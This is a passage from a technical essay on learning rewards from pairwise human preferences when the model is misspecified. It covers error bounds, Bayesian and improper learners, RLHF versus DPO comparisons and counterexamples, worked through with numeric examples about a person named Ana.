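where K depends on how heavy the tails of the gradient at θ° are. Misspecification can increase d_eff, but it doesn't have to. In the example with rewards 0, 3 and 3, it is 0.87 for a single parameter.

The excess loss L(θ̂) − L(θ°) has a bound of the same order, so the number of comparisons needed to get within ε of the lowest loss is proportional to 1/ε. A wrong model therefore does not necessarily require the 1/ε² scaling in the finite-class formula. Ostrovskii and Bach get the faster rate by using the curvature of the loss, which Hoeffding's inequality does not take into account.

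They also avoid the factor 1/γ, which in earlier bounds came from the smallest slope of σ anywhere in Θ. If a reward difference changes by t, the slope of σ changes by a factor of at most e^|t|. The curvature therefore stays nearly the same between θ° and an estimate close to it, and the curvature in distant parts of Θ doesn't matter. The bounds depend instead on how Σ, here the expected value of uuᵀ, compares with H, the curvature at θ°. This comparison is measured by ρ, the smallest number for which ρH − Σ has no negative eigenvalue.

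In Ana's original case 2, with rewards 0, 1 and 0, θ° is zero and the slope of σ at zero is 1/4, so ρ = 4 whatever the size limit. By comparison, the old factor 1/γ is about 22,000 for B = 5.

The bound applies only once n is of order ρ·d·d_eff, or of order max(ρ·d_eff, d log d) under somewhat stronger assumptions about the data. For normally distributed features, ρ grows at most like the cube of ‖θ°‖_Σ, but for an adversarially chosen distribution, ρ can grow exponentially with the size limit.

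Ostrovskii and Bach assume that the gradient of L is zero at θ°, which rules out the case 1 examples, where θ° lies on the edge. For linear rewards, the argument from the previous section fills the gap, because the nonzero gradient can only help. For large enough n this gives

‖θ̂ − θ°‖_Σ ≤ (C/γ)·√((d + log(1/δ))/n),

with the factor 1/γ back in place. For nonlinear rewards, the Hessian problem described earlier stands in the way of a general bound on ‖θ̂ − θ°‖.

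### When the true parameters lie outside the size limit

In case 1, θ* exists, so we can ask how far θ° is from it. Assume that rewards are linear and that the eigenvalues of the Hessian of L lie between m and M on a convex set that contains both Θ and θ*. Since θ* generated the choices, the gradient of L is zero there. Taylor's theorem then gives, for every θ in the set,

(m/2)‖θ − θ*‖² ≤ L(θ) − L(θ*) ≤ (M/2)‖θ − θ*‖².

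Let θ_near be the point of Θ closest to θ*. It has at least as high an expected loss as θ°, because θ° has the lowest in Θ. Therefore

(m/2)‖θ° − θ*‖² ≤ L(θ°) − L(θ*) ≤ L(θ_near) − L(θ*) ≤ (M/2)‖θ_near − θ*‖²,

and taking square roots gives

‖θ° − θ*‖ ≤ √(M/m)·dist(θ*, Θ).

By the triangle inequality, the total error then satisfies

‖θ̂ − θ*‖ ≤ ‖θ̂ − θ°‖ + √(M/m)·dist(θ*, Θ).

The first term shrinks like 1/√n by the bounds above, and the second doesn't depend on n. The error is also at least dist(θ*, Θ), because θ̂ is in Θ. So for linear rewards, the answer to Chen and colleagues' open question, read literally, is yes. If θ* lies only slightly outside Θ, the estimate ends up close to θ*.

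If θ* = 3, Θ = [−2, 2] and pairs are one step apart, the limit is 2, so the error stays at 1. The second derivative of the loss is the slope of σ, which is largest at θ = 0, where it is 0.25, and smallest at θ = 3, where it is 0.045. The bound is therefore √(0.25/0.045) × 1 ≈ 2.35. This is 2.35 times the actual error because, with one parameter and a convex loss, θ° is always the nearest point.

The bound gets much looser as θ* moves away from the hypothesis space. If θ* = 6, the true error is 4 but the bound is about 40, because σ is almost flat at 6. The result describes how the error behaves, but an analyst can't compute the bound from the data alone, because calculating m requires knowing roughly where θ* is.

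With several parameters, θ° can differ from the point of Θ nearest to θ*. Suppose Ana values both steps and politeness, with θ* = (3, 1), and Θ contains the vectors of length at most 2. Half of her comparisons are between answers that differ by one step, and half are between answers that differ by one unit of politeness. The nearest point of Θ is (1.90, 0.63), which keeps the 3:1 ratio of the weights. The learner instead approaches (1.83, 0.81), a ratio of about 2.3:1. Its weight for steps is less accurate than the nearest point's because Ana's choices between answers that differ by a step are already lopsided, so an error in that weight changes the predicted probabilities less.

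The two limits are at nearly the same distance from θ*, 1.16 and 1.19, but they can rank answers differently. If one answer has one more step and the other is 2.5 units more polite, Ana prefers the one with the extra step, by 3 to 2.5, and the nearest point also ranks it higher. But the learner ranks the more polite answer higher, by 2.02 to 1.83.

An analyst can see signs of case 1 when rewards are linear and the data cover every direction of θ. The expected loss then has a single minimum, at θ*. If θ* lies outside Θ, θ° must be on the edge of Θ, and with enough data θ̂ is too. If θ̂ is on the edge, the analyst can raise B and fit again, although the larger B weakens the guarantees that depend on γ.

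### When no parameters give the true reward

In case 2 there is no θ* to measure from, but each pair still has a true reward difference, η*. The Bradley-Terry model still holds for the true reward, so q = σ(η*).

The divergence between σ(η*) and σ(η_θ) equals the error of a first-order Taylor expansion of log(1 + e^z) around η*, evaluated at η_θ. The second derivative of this function is the slope of σ, which is at most 1/4. If g is its smallest value over all the true and learned reward differences, then

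(g/2)(η_θ − η*)² ≤ divergence ≤ (1/8)(η_θ − η*)².

Let e(θ) be the root-mean-square error in the reward difference over the pairs in the data distribution, and let A be the smallest value of e(θ) in Θ. A is the approximation error, measured on those pairs. Suppose the learner's expected loss is within ε of the lowest in Θ, as in agnostic PAC learning. Comparing it with the candidate that attains A, as in case 1, gives

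e(θ̂) ≤ √((A²/4 + 2ε)/g).

The term with ε shrinks as comparisons accumulate, and the term with A stays. If A = 0, the error goes to zero.

This argument doesn't use derivatives of the reward with respect to θ, so it holds for neural networks as well as for linear rewards. θ° doesn't have to be unique, so the bound still holds when swapping hidden units gives another optimal θ. The bound also covers case 1. Without realizability, a guarantee on reward differences therefore holds much more generally than one on parameters, as long as training finds a nearly optimal θ. But the guarantee applies only to an average over the pairs that people compare, and both θ° and A depend on how often each pair appears.

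The constants are again weak. In the example with rewards 0, 1 and 0 and B = 1, the smallest root-mean-square error is A = 0.82, and the learner attains it at θ°. With g = 0.105, the bound approaches 1.26 as the number of comparisons goes to infinity. For ε = 0.05, which takes about 33,900 comparisons by the finite-class formula with 1,000 candidates, the bound is 1.59, only slightly below the error of 1.63 at the worst θ in the class.

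The learner doesn't always attain A, even in the limit. With true rewards 0, 3 and 3, e(θ) is smallest at θ = 1.5, where it is 1.22. Maximum likelihood instead approaches θ = 1.18, where the error is 1.31. The two values differ because maximum likelihood minimizes the divergence, which measures errors in predicted probabilities, and an error in a large reward difference hardly changes the probability.

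The best in-class parameter depends on the loss. Minimizing the squared error of the predicted probabilities gives yet another value, 1.10. All three criteria would have the same minimizer if the model were correct. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) makes this point about scoring rules in general, which can have different targets only when the model is wrong.

The no-free-lunch theorem in *Understanding Machine Learning* limits how well one can avoid case 2 by making Θ large enough to contain every plausible reward. For any learner of binary labels that sees fewer than half of the possible inputs, there is a distribution that some function labels perfectly, but on which the learner has an error of at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. So the hypothesis space must be restricted in some way, and any restriction excludes some rewards.

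### Bayesian learners

A Bayesian learner multiplies a prior distribution over Θ by the likelihood to get a posterior distribution instead of a single estimate. Although the posterior represents uncertainty, it usually does not reveal that the model is wrong. Robert Berk studied the limit of the posterior under a wrong model in 1966, and Jewson summarizes the theory that followed. Under regularity conditions, the posterior concentrates around θ°, just as the maximum likelihood estimate does.

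The posterior's spread is also wrong in general. For large n, the posterior is approximately normal with covariance H⁻¹/n, but its centre varies across samples with the sandwich covariance, H⁻¹GH⁻¹/n. A 95% credible interval therefore need not contain θ°, or the true parameters, 95% of the time.

Case 1 is worse. If Ana's learner has a uniform prior on [−2, 2], θ* = 3, and she makes 10,000 comparisons one step apart, the posterior typically has 95% of its mass within about 0.004 of 2, so the learner is almost certain of a value that is wrong by 1.

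A normal prior centred on zero would solve this problem. It also makes large values of θ less likely, but it doesn't rule any out. As Jewson notes, the influence of the prior fades with more data, so the posterior moves to 3. The same holds for a maximum likelihood learner that subtracts a penalty on ‖θ‖² with a fixed total weight instead of imposing a hard limit. Neither change helps in case 2, because the fault is in the likelihood.

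A common repair is to raise the likelihood to a power w, called the learning rate, before multiplying it by the prior. Values below 1 make the posterior wider. Jewson points out that a single w cannot in general give every parameter the right spread. The target also remains θ°, because scaling the log-likelihood by w does not change which θ maximizes its expectation.

The posterior can fail to concentrate around θ°. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, ran Bayesian linear regression on data whose noise varied from point to point, although the model assumed constant noise. As the sample grew, the posterior put its mass on models with more and more dimensions. They show that the standard conditions for consistency under misspecification do not hold in this setting, so the result doesn't contradict the earlier theorems.

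Their remedy, SafeBayes, learns w from the data. It performed well in their experiments, which used regression rather than comparisons. For a fixed set of features, the log loss of linear rewards is convex and the ordinary result applies. That guarantee does not extend to a reward learner that averages over ever larger sets of features.

### Predictors outside the hypothesis space

Kearns and colleagues allowed the learner to choose from a larger class than the one it competes with. Such a learner is called improper, whereas a proper learner must return a member of Θ. The difference between the two is large for logistic regression.

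*Logistic Regression* (Foster, Kale and colleagues, 2018) uses an improper learner that averages probabilities. In the simplest version, the learner starts with equal weight on each of |H| candidate values of θ. Before each comparison, it predicts the weighted average of the candidates' probabilities. It then multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability that candidate gave to the actual choice, and rescales the weights to sum to one. This is Bayesian updating with a uniform prior, but the guarantee doesn't require any candidate to be right.

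The proof multiplies together the probabilities that the learner gave to the n actual choices. By the rules of conditional probability, this product equals the average of the candidates' corresponding products. That average is at least 1/|H| times the best candidate's product. Taking −ln of both sides shows that the learner's total loss exceeds the best candidate's by at most ln |H|. With 1,000 candidates, the total excess is at most about 6.9 after any number of comparisons.

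If the comparisons are independent draws, averaging the predictors from all n rounds gives one predictor with an expected excess loss of at most 6.9/n. For an expected excess of 0.05, 139 comparisons are then enough, while the finite-class formula requires 135,600 for Ana's learner with B = 2. The two numbers aren't quite comparable, because the first comes from a bound on an average over samples and the second from a bound that holds with 95% probability. Foster and colleagues use a more elaborate procedure to bound the excess loss with high probability. Their bound is of order d·log(Bn)/n for linear predictors with d parameters and two possible labels.

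Earlier bounds for proper learners either shrank like 1/n but contained a factor e^B, or contained only a factor B but shrank like 1/√n. Hazan and colleagues showed in 2014 that a proper learner cannot avoid this trade-off, because its total excess loss can be of order √n if B is at least of order log n. *On the sample complexity of parameter estimation in logistic regression* (2023) notes that their construction relies on misspecification. The exponential factor in guarantees for θ̂ is therefore partly unavoidable when the model is wrong and the estimate must lie in Θ.

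Foster and colleagues' algorithm runs in polynomial time, but they do not consider it practical, because it must sample from a distribution over Θ at every step. *Efficient improper learning for online logistic regression* (2020) replaces the sampling with an optimization. Before predicting, the learner adds the new input to its data twice, once with each possible label, and fits θ to the result. The fitted θ depends on the input, so no single member of Θ produces all the predictions.

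Improper learning approaches the best in-class loss faster, but its predictions aren't necessarily closer to the truth. When θ* = 3 and Θ = [−2, 2], every candidate predicts at most 88% for a pair one step apart, so any average of them does too. When the true rewards for one, two and three steps are 0, 1 and 0, every candidate predicts the same probability that two steps are preferred to one as that three are preferred to two. An average of the candidates does the same, although the true probabilities are 73% and 27%.

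The method also does not yield parameters. Suppose the learner puts equal weight on θ = 0 and θ = 2. Its average prediction is 69% for pairs one step apart and 74% for pairs two steps apart. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these probabilities correspond to reward differences of 0.80 and 1.05. But if each step adds 0.80, two steps must add 1.60, so no reward function produces both predictions. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to predict Ana's choices, but a developer who wants to train a policy against a learned reward would have to choose some θ in Θ, and the lower bound for proper learners would then apply again.

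## Theorems about the true reward lost by the resulting policy

Because the suboptimality gap requires a true reward but no θ*, several theorems bound it in case 2 as well as in case 1.

### Lost reward without true parameters

The earlier bound on the gap, the largest error in a learned reward difference, assumed a policy that always gives the top-scoring answer. A similar bound holds when developers penalize distance from the reference policy. Let V(π) be the penalized value of a policy, its expected true reward minus β·KL(π‖π_ref), where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence averaged over prompts. Let π_β be the policy with the highest V. If r_π = β log(π/π_ref) is the implicit reward of a policy π, as in DPO, a short calculation gives

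V(π_β) − V(π) + β·KL(π_β‖π) = E[(r*(y) − r*(y′)) − (r_π(y) − r_π(y′))],

where r* is the true reward, y comes from π_β and y′ comes from π. A divergence is never negative, so the lost value is at most the largest error in an implicit reward difference. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, use this argument for both DPO and two-stage RLHF. In RLHF, if the policy class can represent the optimum for the learned reward, the implicit reward equals the learned one up to a constant per prompt, and only the reward model's error counts. Otherwise the bound gains a second term for the mismatch between the two. No θ* appears anywhere.

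### When the true reward is only close to linear

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, apply this idea to linear rewards with d_R parameters and log-linear policies with d_P parameters. A log-linear policy gives answer y to prompt x a probability proportional to exp(θᵀψ(x, y)), where ψ(x, y) is a feature vector. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and feature vectors have norm at most 1. The true reward need not be linear, but some linear reward in the class must be within ε_app of it for every prompt and answer. ε_app is a stricter measure of approximation error than the root-mean-square error A used above, which covers only the pairs that people compare.

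For two-stage RLHF, their Theorem 6.1 states that with high probability

G ≤ D + Õ(Λ_R·√(d_R/n)) + 2ε_app,

where Õ hides constants and logarithms.

- G is the suboptimality gap in true reward, without the penalty.
- D is the cost of training with a penalty that G does not count. It is at most β·KL(π_opt‖π_ref), where π_opt is the best policy without a penalty. If the reference policy gives the best answer 1% of the time, the divergence is ln 100 ≈ 4.6.
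- Λ_R·√(d_R/n) is the estimation error. Λ_R = 1/√(λ + α) measures coverage, with α again the smallest eigenvalue of Σ. Since α is at most 4/d_R, Λ_R is at least about √d_R/2 for small λ.
- 2ε_app is the approximation error, counted once for the best answer and once for the answer the policy gives instead.

Theorem 6.2 gives the corresponding bound for DPO:

G ≤ D + Õ(Λ_P·d_P/(βn)) + min{2ε_app, O(β·KL(π_θ*‖π_β))}.

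Λ_P measures the coverage of the policy features, and π_θ* is the log-linear policy that best fits π_β. The estimation error shrinks like 1/n because the penalized value is flat at its maximum, so a small error in the parameters lowers the value only in proportion to the square of that error. But the estimation error also contains a factor of 1/β, so DPO cannot use a very small β. Setting β = √(d_P/n) brings the term back to Λ_P·√(d_P/n).

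Suppose d_R = d_P = 100, Λ_R = Λ_P = 5, ε_app = 0.05, KL(π_opt‖π_ref) = 4.6 and KL(π_θ*‖π_β) = 2. Suppose also that the hidden constants are 1 and both methods use β = √(d_P/n).

| Term | RLHF, n = 1 million | DPO, n = 1 million | RLHF, n = 100 million | DPO, n = 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the penalty | 0.046 | 0.046 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Estimation error | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
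| Approximation error | 0.100 | 0.020 | 0.100 | 0.002 |
| Bound on G | 0.196 | 0.116 | 0.110 | 0.012 |

Setting β close to zero could remove the first term of the RLHF bound, but the bound would still level off at 0.1. The DPO bound goes to zero, and Nika and colleagues conclude that tuning β can avoid the approximation error in DPO.

That conclusion depends on KL(π_θ*‖π_β) staying at 2 as β falls, but π_β changes with β. For any policy π, β·KL(π‖π_β) equals V(π_β) − V(π), so the last term in Theorem 6.2 is the value lost by using the best log-linear policy instead of π_β. In Ana's case 2, the true rewards are 0, 1 and 0, the reference policy is uniform, and the log-linear policies are proportional to exp(θk). The uniform policy is the best of these for every β. The term β·KL rises as β falls, from 0.12 at β = 1 to 0.56 at β = 0.1 and 0.66 at β = 0.01.

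Nika and colleagues assume that the divergence is bounded. They also begin their analysis by assuming that π_β is log-linear, so π_θ* = π_β and the term is zero. Even under this assumption, the parameters of π_β grow like 1/β, so a fixed bound on the norm of θ excludes π_β once β is small enough. DPO avoids the constant only if its policy class is rich enough to approximate π_β as β shrinks.

The constant in Theorem 6.1 is too small for maximum likelihood, because the learner approaches θ°, which can be further from the truth than the closest linear reward. The constant would be right if the learner returned that closest reward. Suppose the true rewards for one, two and three steps are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.90. The reward θk with θ = 0.25 is within 0.15 of all three, so 2ε_app = 0.30. If Ana compares only one-step with two-step answers, she slightly prefers one step. Rewards in the class cannot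 be negative, so with enough data the learner returns θ = 0. RLHF then returns the reference policy, which loses 0.35 if it is uniform. The theorem's bound is only 0.30 plus at most 1.1β, which is less than 0.35 when β is small.

The bound on average reward error from the previous section gives a valid replacement. For n → ∞ and λ = 0, the constant 2ε_app becomes

(2 + 2Λ_R(2 + 1/√g))·ε_app,

where g is the smallest slope of σ over the possible reward differences. With rewards between 0 and 1, g is at least 0.197, so the factor is at most about 2 + 8.5Λ_R. The extra coverage factor appears because a small average error on compared pairs can become a larger error on other answers. For Λ_R = 5 the factor is about 45, so ε_app would have to be below 0.022 for the bound to say anything about rewards between 0 and 1. The lost reward is still proportional to ε_app, but the proportion depends on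 the data.

### A limited reward model or a limited policy

Shi and colleagues compare the two methods when the learner has unlimited data and solves every optimization exactly. They measure performance by V because both methods are designed to maximize it. Their analysis does not require linear rewards.

Their proofs compare the reward functions that RLHF and DPO learn. Let F be the class of reward models, Π the class of policies, and F_Π the implicit rewards of the policies in Π. Both methods choose a reward function by maximum likelihood, RLHF from F and DPO from F_Π. RLHF then searches Π for the best policy under its learned reward. DPO needs no search because its fitted policy is already optimal for its implicit reward. Which method does better therefore depends on which learned reward leads to the better policy.

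Most of their examples use three answers and can easily be restated for Ana. Suppose she likes short answers and thorough ones but finds two steps neither quick nor complete, so the true rewards for one, two and three steps are 1, 0 and 1. Let β = 0.1 and let the reference policy be uniform. The best policy splits its answers almost evenly between one and three steps, with a penalized value of 0.959. A learner that fits θk to equal numbers of comparisons of each pair returns θ = 0, because Ana's preference for one step over two cancels her preference for three over two.

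**Only the policy class is limited.** Let F contain every reward function and Π only policies proportional to exp(θk). RLHF learns the true rewards and then finds the best policy in Π. Instead of splitting its answers, this policy almost always gives three steps (or, equally well, one step), for a value of 0.890. DPO fits θ = 0 and returns the uniform policy, with a value of 0.667. Making β smaller does not help DPO, which appears to conflict with Nika and colleagues' conclusion. In general, RLHF is at least as good as DPO here because it maximizes the correct objective over Π.

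**Only the reward class is limited.** Now let F contain only the rewards θk and Π contain every policy. The results reverse, and RLHF does worse than DPO. RLHF learns a constant reward and returns the reference policy, which has a value of 0.667, while DPO reaches 0.959. If Π contains π_β, then F_Π contains the true reward up to a constant per prompt, so realizability holds for DPO even though it fails for RLHF.

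The limits of F account for only part of RLHF's loss here. F also contains the reward θk with θ = 1, and optimizing a policy against it would give 0.890. Maximum likelihood does not select this reward because it predicts Ana's choices badly. Shi and colleagues show that the gradient of the lost value with respect to the reward parameters matches that of a squared error in reward differences, averaged over pairs drawn from the resulting policy. Maximum likelihood instead compares choice probabilities on the pairs in the data.

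**Both classes are limited.** If F and F_Π contain the same rewards up to constants, the two methods solve the same likelihood problem and reach the same value. If one class contains the other, either method can be better.

Suppose F is the smaller class and contains a single reward function, which falls by 0.1 with each added step. Its reward for three-step answers is wrong, but it moves the policy away from two-step answers. RLHF then produces answers of one, two and three steps with probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, for a value of 0.729. DPO, whose policies are proportional to exp(θk), stays at 0.667. To get the opposite result, Shi and colleagues let Π contain every policy except π_β and let F contain only the rewards θk. DPO can then get arbitrarily close to π_β, while RLHF stays at 0.667.

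If F is the larger class, RLHF can do better because it has an additional, better-fitting reward to choose from. The example in which RLHF does worse is much less persuasive, because the two resulting policies differ in value by only about 0.000005. In that example, Π contains only policies with θ ≥ 10, and the additional reward has the right shape but is twice as large as it should be. RLHF chooses θ ≈ 20, while DPO chooses θ = 10, which is almost exactly optimal.

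| Reward class F | Policy class Π | Result with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|
| Contains the true reward | Contains π_β | Equal |
| Contains the true reward | Too small | RLHF is at least as good |
| Too small | Contains π_β | DPO is at least as good |
| Too small | Too small, with F_Π = F | Equal |
| Too small | Too small, with one of F and F_Π inside the other | Either can be better |

Online DPO, which collects new comparisons from the current policy, can change these results. Suppose the rewards for answers with one, two and three steps are 24, 0 and 12, β = 1, and both classes allow only slopes between −2 and 2 per step. RLHF and ordinary DPO reach a value of about 15.6, while online DPO reaches 20.3. This is because more of the new comparisons involve one-step answers as the policy moves towards them, and Ana nearly always prefers them.

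New comparisons don't always help, though. When the rewards are 12, 0 and 12 and only the policy class is limited, online DPO returns the uniform policy, whose value is 8, while RLHF reaches 9.9. This happens even with a sampling method called PILAF. PILAF chooses pairs so that the DPO objective approximates V when the implicit reward is nearly right, but in this example the implicit reward is far from right.

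Shi and colleagues argue that a policy needs a richer class than a reward model does. A reward model scores a finished answer, but a language model chooses one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To behave optimally, it must account at each token for the rewards of all possible continuations, weighted by their probability under the reference policy. A network large enough to represent the reward may therefore be too small to represent π_β. However, developers often use a reward model much smaller than the policy, such as 6 billion parameters against 175 billion, which makes a limited reward class more likely.

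The difference in difficulty also affects estimation error when both classes contain the truth. Shi and colleagues construct a two-token task in which only k of d reward parameters are nonzero. A reward learner that searches all sets of k parameters has a squared error of order k·log(d)/n, but no DPO estimator can do better than order d/n in the worst case. This search is impractical for large d. A practical alternative, which penalizes the sum of the absolute parameter values, has an error bound of order √(k·log(d)/n). The lower bound for DPO requires n to be at least of order d², and for such n the practical learner's bound is larger than d/n, so RLHF has a proven advantage only when it uses the impractical search.

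### Losses that grow with the square of the error

The loss measured by V can be much smaller than the bounds above, which are proportional to the approximation error. Suppose the learned reward is within ζ of the true one everywhere, and the policy π is exactly optimal for the learned reward. A second-order Taylor expansion shows that V(π_β) − V(π) equals the variance of the reward error under some intermediate policy, divided by 2β. The error lies between −ζ and ζ, so its variance is at most ζ² and the loss is at most ζ²/(2β). For ζ = 0.05 and β = 0.1, this bound is 0.0125, while the linear bound 2ζ is 0.1. The linear bound is tighter only when β is below ζ/4.

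Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, prove a result of this kind for a learner that collects its own data. In each of T rounds, the learner sees a prompt, gives an answer and observes a noisy numerical reward. Its class contains N reward functions, and ζ is the largest error of the best one. The learner fits a reward by least squares and adds a bonus for uncertainty, plus ζ itself. It then draws its next answer from the optimal penalized policy for this optimistic reward. With probability at least 1 − δ, its total lost value, or regret, is at most of order

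η·(d·log(NT/δ) + Tζ²), with η = 1/β.

Here d is the eluder dimension, which measures how often reward functions that agree on past data can still disagree on a new answer. The first term grows slowly with T, while the second adds ηζ² every round. If N = 1,000, d = 5, δ = 0.05, ζ = 0.05 and β = 0.1, and we ignore the hidden constant, the first term is larger until about round 41,000, after which the second, due to misspecification, is larger. If each episode consists of H successive decisions, the bound becomes Õ(ηH²d + ηH³Tζ²). With ten decisions, the misspecification term per episode is a thousand times larger than with one.

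Much of the improvement from ζ to ζ² comes from comparing the policy with π_β instead of with π_opt, the policy that has the highest true reward. A comparison with π_opt must also include the true reward lost to the penalty, which is at most βK, where K = KL(π_opt‖π_ref). The sum βK + ζ²/(2β) is smallest at β = ζ/√(2K), where it equals ζ√(2K), or about 3ζ for K = 4.6. With this β, the bound is again proportional to the error.

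Hong and colleagues leave learning from comparisons to future work. Their basic algorithm also needs to know ζ, though they describe a way of trying several values. The error must also be at most ζ for every prompt and answer, however rare. *On the Model-Misspecification in Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Yang, 2023) requires the error to be small only on average over the situations that a policy reaches. For K episodes of length H and a function class of complexity d, the algorithm's regret is at most Õ(poly(dH)·(√K + Kζ)), without a penalty. This bound is linear in ζ, but the error in rarely visited situations can be large.

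### Wrong rewards that still select the best action

Upper bounds on lost reward can be very pessimistic. Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Bad Values but Good Behavior*, consider a learner that repeatedly chooses between two actions and observes their rewards. The true rewards are 20 and 3, but the learner assumes they are 3θ and θ. Fitting θ to the first action alone gives 20/3 ≈ 6.7, and fitting it to the second alone gives 3. With any mixture of the two, the least-squares estimate is a weighted average of these values, so it lies between 3 and 6.7. Any positive estimate ranks the first action higher, so a learner that follows its estimate always chooses that action, which has the higher true reward.

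The size of the approximation error doesn't determine the loss. If the true rewards in the example are changed to 20 and 18, the estimate lies between 6.7 and 18, and the learner still chooses correctly. However, every θ gets at least one of the rewards wrong by at least 8.5. A bound of 2ε_app would therefore allow a loss of 17, although the worse action would lose only 2 and the learner never chooses it. If the true rewards were 18 and 20 instead, the approximation error would be similar, at 10.5, but the learner would always choose the worse action and lose 2 each time.

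Banerjee and Gopalan call a set of true rewards robust if the least-squares estimate selects the best action for every mixture of observations. In a linear reward model with d parameters, any d actions whose features determine θ have exactly one θ that fits their true rewards perfectly. The rewards are robust if and only if every θ obtained this way ranks the truly best action first. The proof uses the fact that every weighted least-squares estimate is a weighted average of these values of θ.

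The standard algorithms ε-greedy and LinUCB have regret of order √T over T rounds when the true reward lies in the interior of a robust region, even if observations are noisy and the algorithms are not given the size of the misspecification. ε-greedy usually picks the action with the highest estimated reward but sometimes picks one at random, while LinUCB adds a bonus for uncertainty to each estimate. Earlier worst-case theorems show regret proportional to T for some rewards at a given distance from the model. The results are compatible because those rewards lie outside the robust region.

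Applying the test requires knowing the true rewards, and the test becomes more demanding as the number of actions grows. With 1,000 actions and ten features, there can be about 2.6 × 10²³ sets to check. The result explains how a badly misspecified learner can succeed, but it does not guarantee that a particular learner will.

A similar argument works for Ana's comparisons when the learner has one parameter. If her true rewards are 0, 3 and 4, fitting each of the three pairs separately gives θ = 3, 1 and 2. With unlimited data, the maximum likelihood estimate lies between 1 and 3 for any mixture of pairs, so three-step answers always rank first. If her true rewards are 0, 1 and 0, the separate fits give 1, −1 and 0, and the sign of the estimate depends on the mixture.

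### Letting the hypothesis space grow

The learner can avoid a fixed approximation error by enlarging the hypothesis space as it collects more data. In case 1 this means raising the size limit B. The estimation bound for Ana's single parameter is roughly proportional to e^(2B)/√n. If B = ln(n)/8, the bound still goes to zero, at a rate of roughly n^(−1/4), and Θ eventually contains any θ*. However, B grows so slowly that Θ contains θ* = 2 only after about 8.9 million comparisons.

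In case 2 the learner needs more features or a larger network. In Nika and colleagues' bound, a larger d_R can lower ε_app but raises √(d_R/n). Suppose the true reward is a smooth function of m variables with two bounded derivatives. Standard approximation theory then gives an error of about d^(−2/m) for a suitable family with d parameters. Leaving out constants, the average error in a reward difference is about d^(−2/m) + √(d/n). With two variables and a million comparisons, the trade-off is as follows:

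| Parameters | Approximation error | Estimation error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.003 | 0.103 |
| 159 | 0.006 | 0.013 | 0.019 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

The best choice is about 159 parameters. With 100 million comparisons, it is about 740, and the error falls to 0.004. No fixed family achieves this. But the number of variables matters greatly. With 20 variables and a million comparisons, the best choice is about 6,800 parameters, and the error is still about 0.50.

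In *Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2024) study how neural networks can avoid this problem. Their data may have many coordinates but lie on a manifold, a surface of much lower dimension. For example, an image of a two-jointed robot arm may contain thousands of pixels, but two angles determine the arm's position. The analysis limits the network's depth, width, weight sizes and number of nonzero weights to balance the two errors, without assuming that the network can represent the true reward exactly.

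The algorithm first fits rewards to human choices by maximum likelihood, then uses a second set of networks to estimate the long-run value of a given policy. In each choice, the person can also pick a fixed option with zero reward, which removes the arbitrary additive constant in the rewards. Li and colleagues prove that with suitably chosen networks, the error in the policy's value depends mostly on the dimension of the manifold rather than the number of coordinates. If the reward is smooth enough, learning from preferences is almost as efficient as learning from observed rewards.

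This theorem applies to evaluating a policy chosen in advance. Policy optimization is harder because it looks for answers with high estimated reward, and so tends to find those whose reward the learner overestimates. The theorem replaces realizability with assumptions about smoothness and low dimension, but still assumes that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model or its extension to several options.

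## Counterexamples in which the choice of comparisons decides the result

When the true reward parameters lie outside the hypothesis space, the best-fitting parameters inside it depend on how often each pair of answers appears in the data. The choice of comparisons can therefore determine whether training raises or lowers the true reward, even with unlimited data.

### The projection behind DPO

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, study DPO when its policies cannot express the true reward r*. They assume that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model and fix the number of comparisons, n(a, a′), for each pair of answers. Their Proposition 1 states that the policy with the lowest expected DPO loss has the implicit reward

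r_DPO = argmin over r in F_Π of Σ n(a, a′)·KL(σ(r*(a) − r*(a′)) ‖ σ(r(a) − r(a′))),

where F_Π is again the set of implicit rewards of the policies in the class. This is the Kullback-Leibler projection described earlier, with each pair weighted by its number of comparisons. If F_Π contains r* up to a constant, all the terms can be zero at once and the weights don't matter. Otherwise, a better fit on one pair can mean a worse fit on another, and the weights settle the trade-off.

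Gopalan and colleagues regard this second situation as typical, because a language model has far fewer parameters than there are combinations of prompts and answers. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025), which drops the assumption that σ is the right link between rewards and choices, has the same difficulty. Bounding the distance from the best-fitting policy to the truth requires the expected loss to rise in proportion to that distance, and the paper leaves such a theory to future work. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the earlier bound on average reward error provides something similar, but only for the pairs that people compare.

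### Three answers and one parameter

Suppose Ana's true rewards for three answers are 2, 3 and 1. Only differences between rewards matter, so we can subtract 1 from each and use 1, 2 and 0. The policy has one parameter, θ, and gives the answers probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. At the start θ = 0, so each answer has a probability of one third and the average reward is 1.

Up to a constant, the implicit rewards are βθ, −βθ and 0. The policy can therefore favour answer 1 over answer 2 or the reverse, but the implicit reward of answer 3 is always halfway between the other two. Ana's rewards don't fit this pattern, because answer 3 is the worst of the three.

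Fitting each pair separately gives three different values of βθ:

- Answers 1 and 2 differ by −1 in true reward and by 2βθ in implicit reward, so βθ = −0.5.
- Answers 1 and 3 differ by 1 and by βθ, so βθ = 1.
- Answers 2 and 3 differ by 2 and by −βθ, so βθ = −2.

With unlimited data, DPO returns a value of θ between −2 and 1 that depends on the mix of comparisons. If Ana mostly compares answers 1 and 3, DPO correctly learns that answer 1 is better than answer 3. But it can only express this by raising θ, which also lowers the probability of answer 2, the best one.

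At θ = 0.1, the probabilities are 36.7%, 30.1% and 33.2%, and the average reward is

(e^0.1 + 2e^(−0.1))/(1 + e^0.1 + e^(−0.1)) ≈ 0.968.

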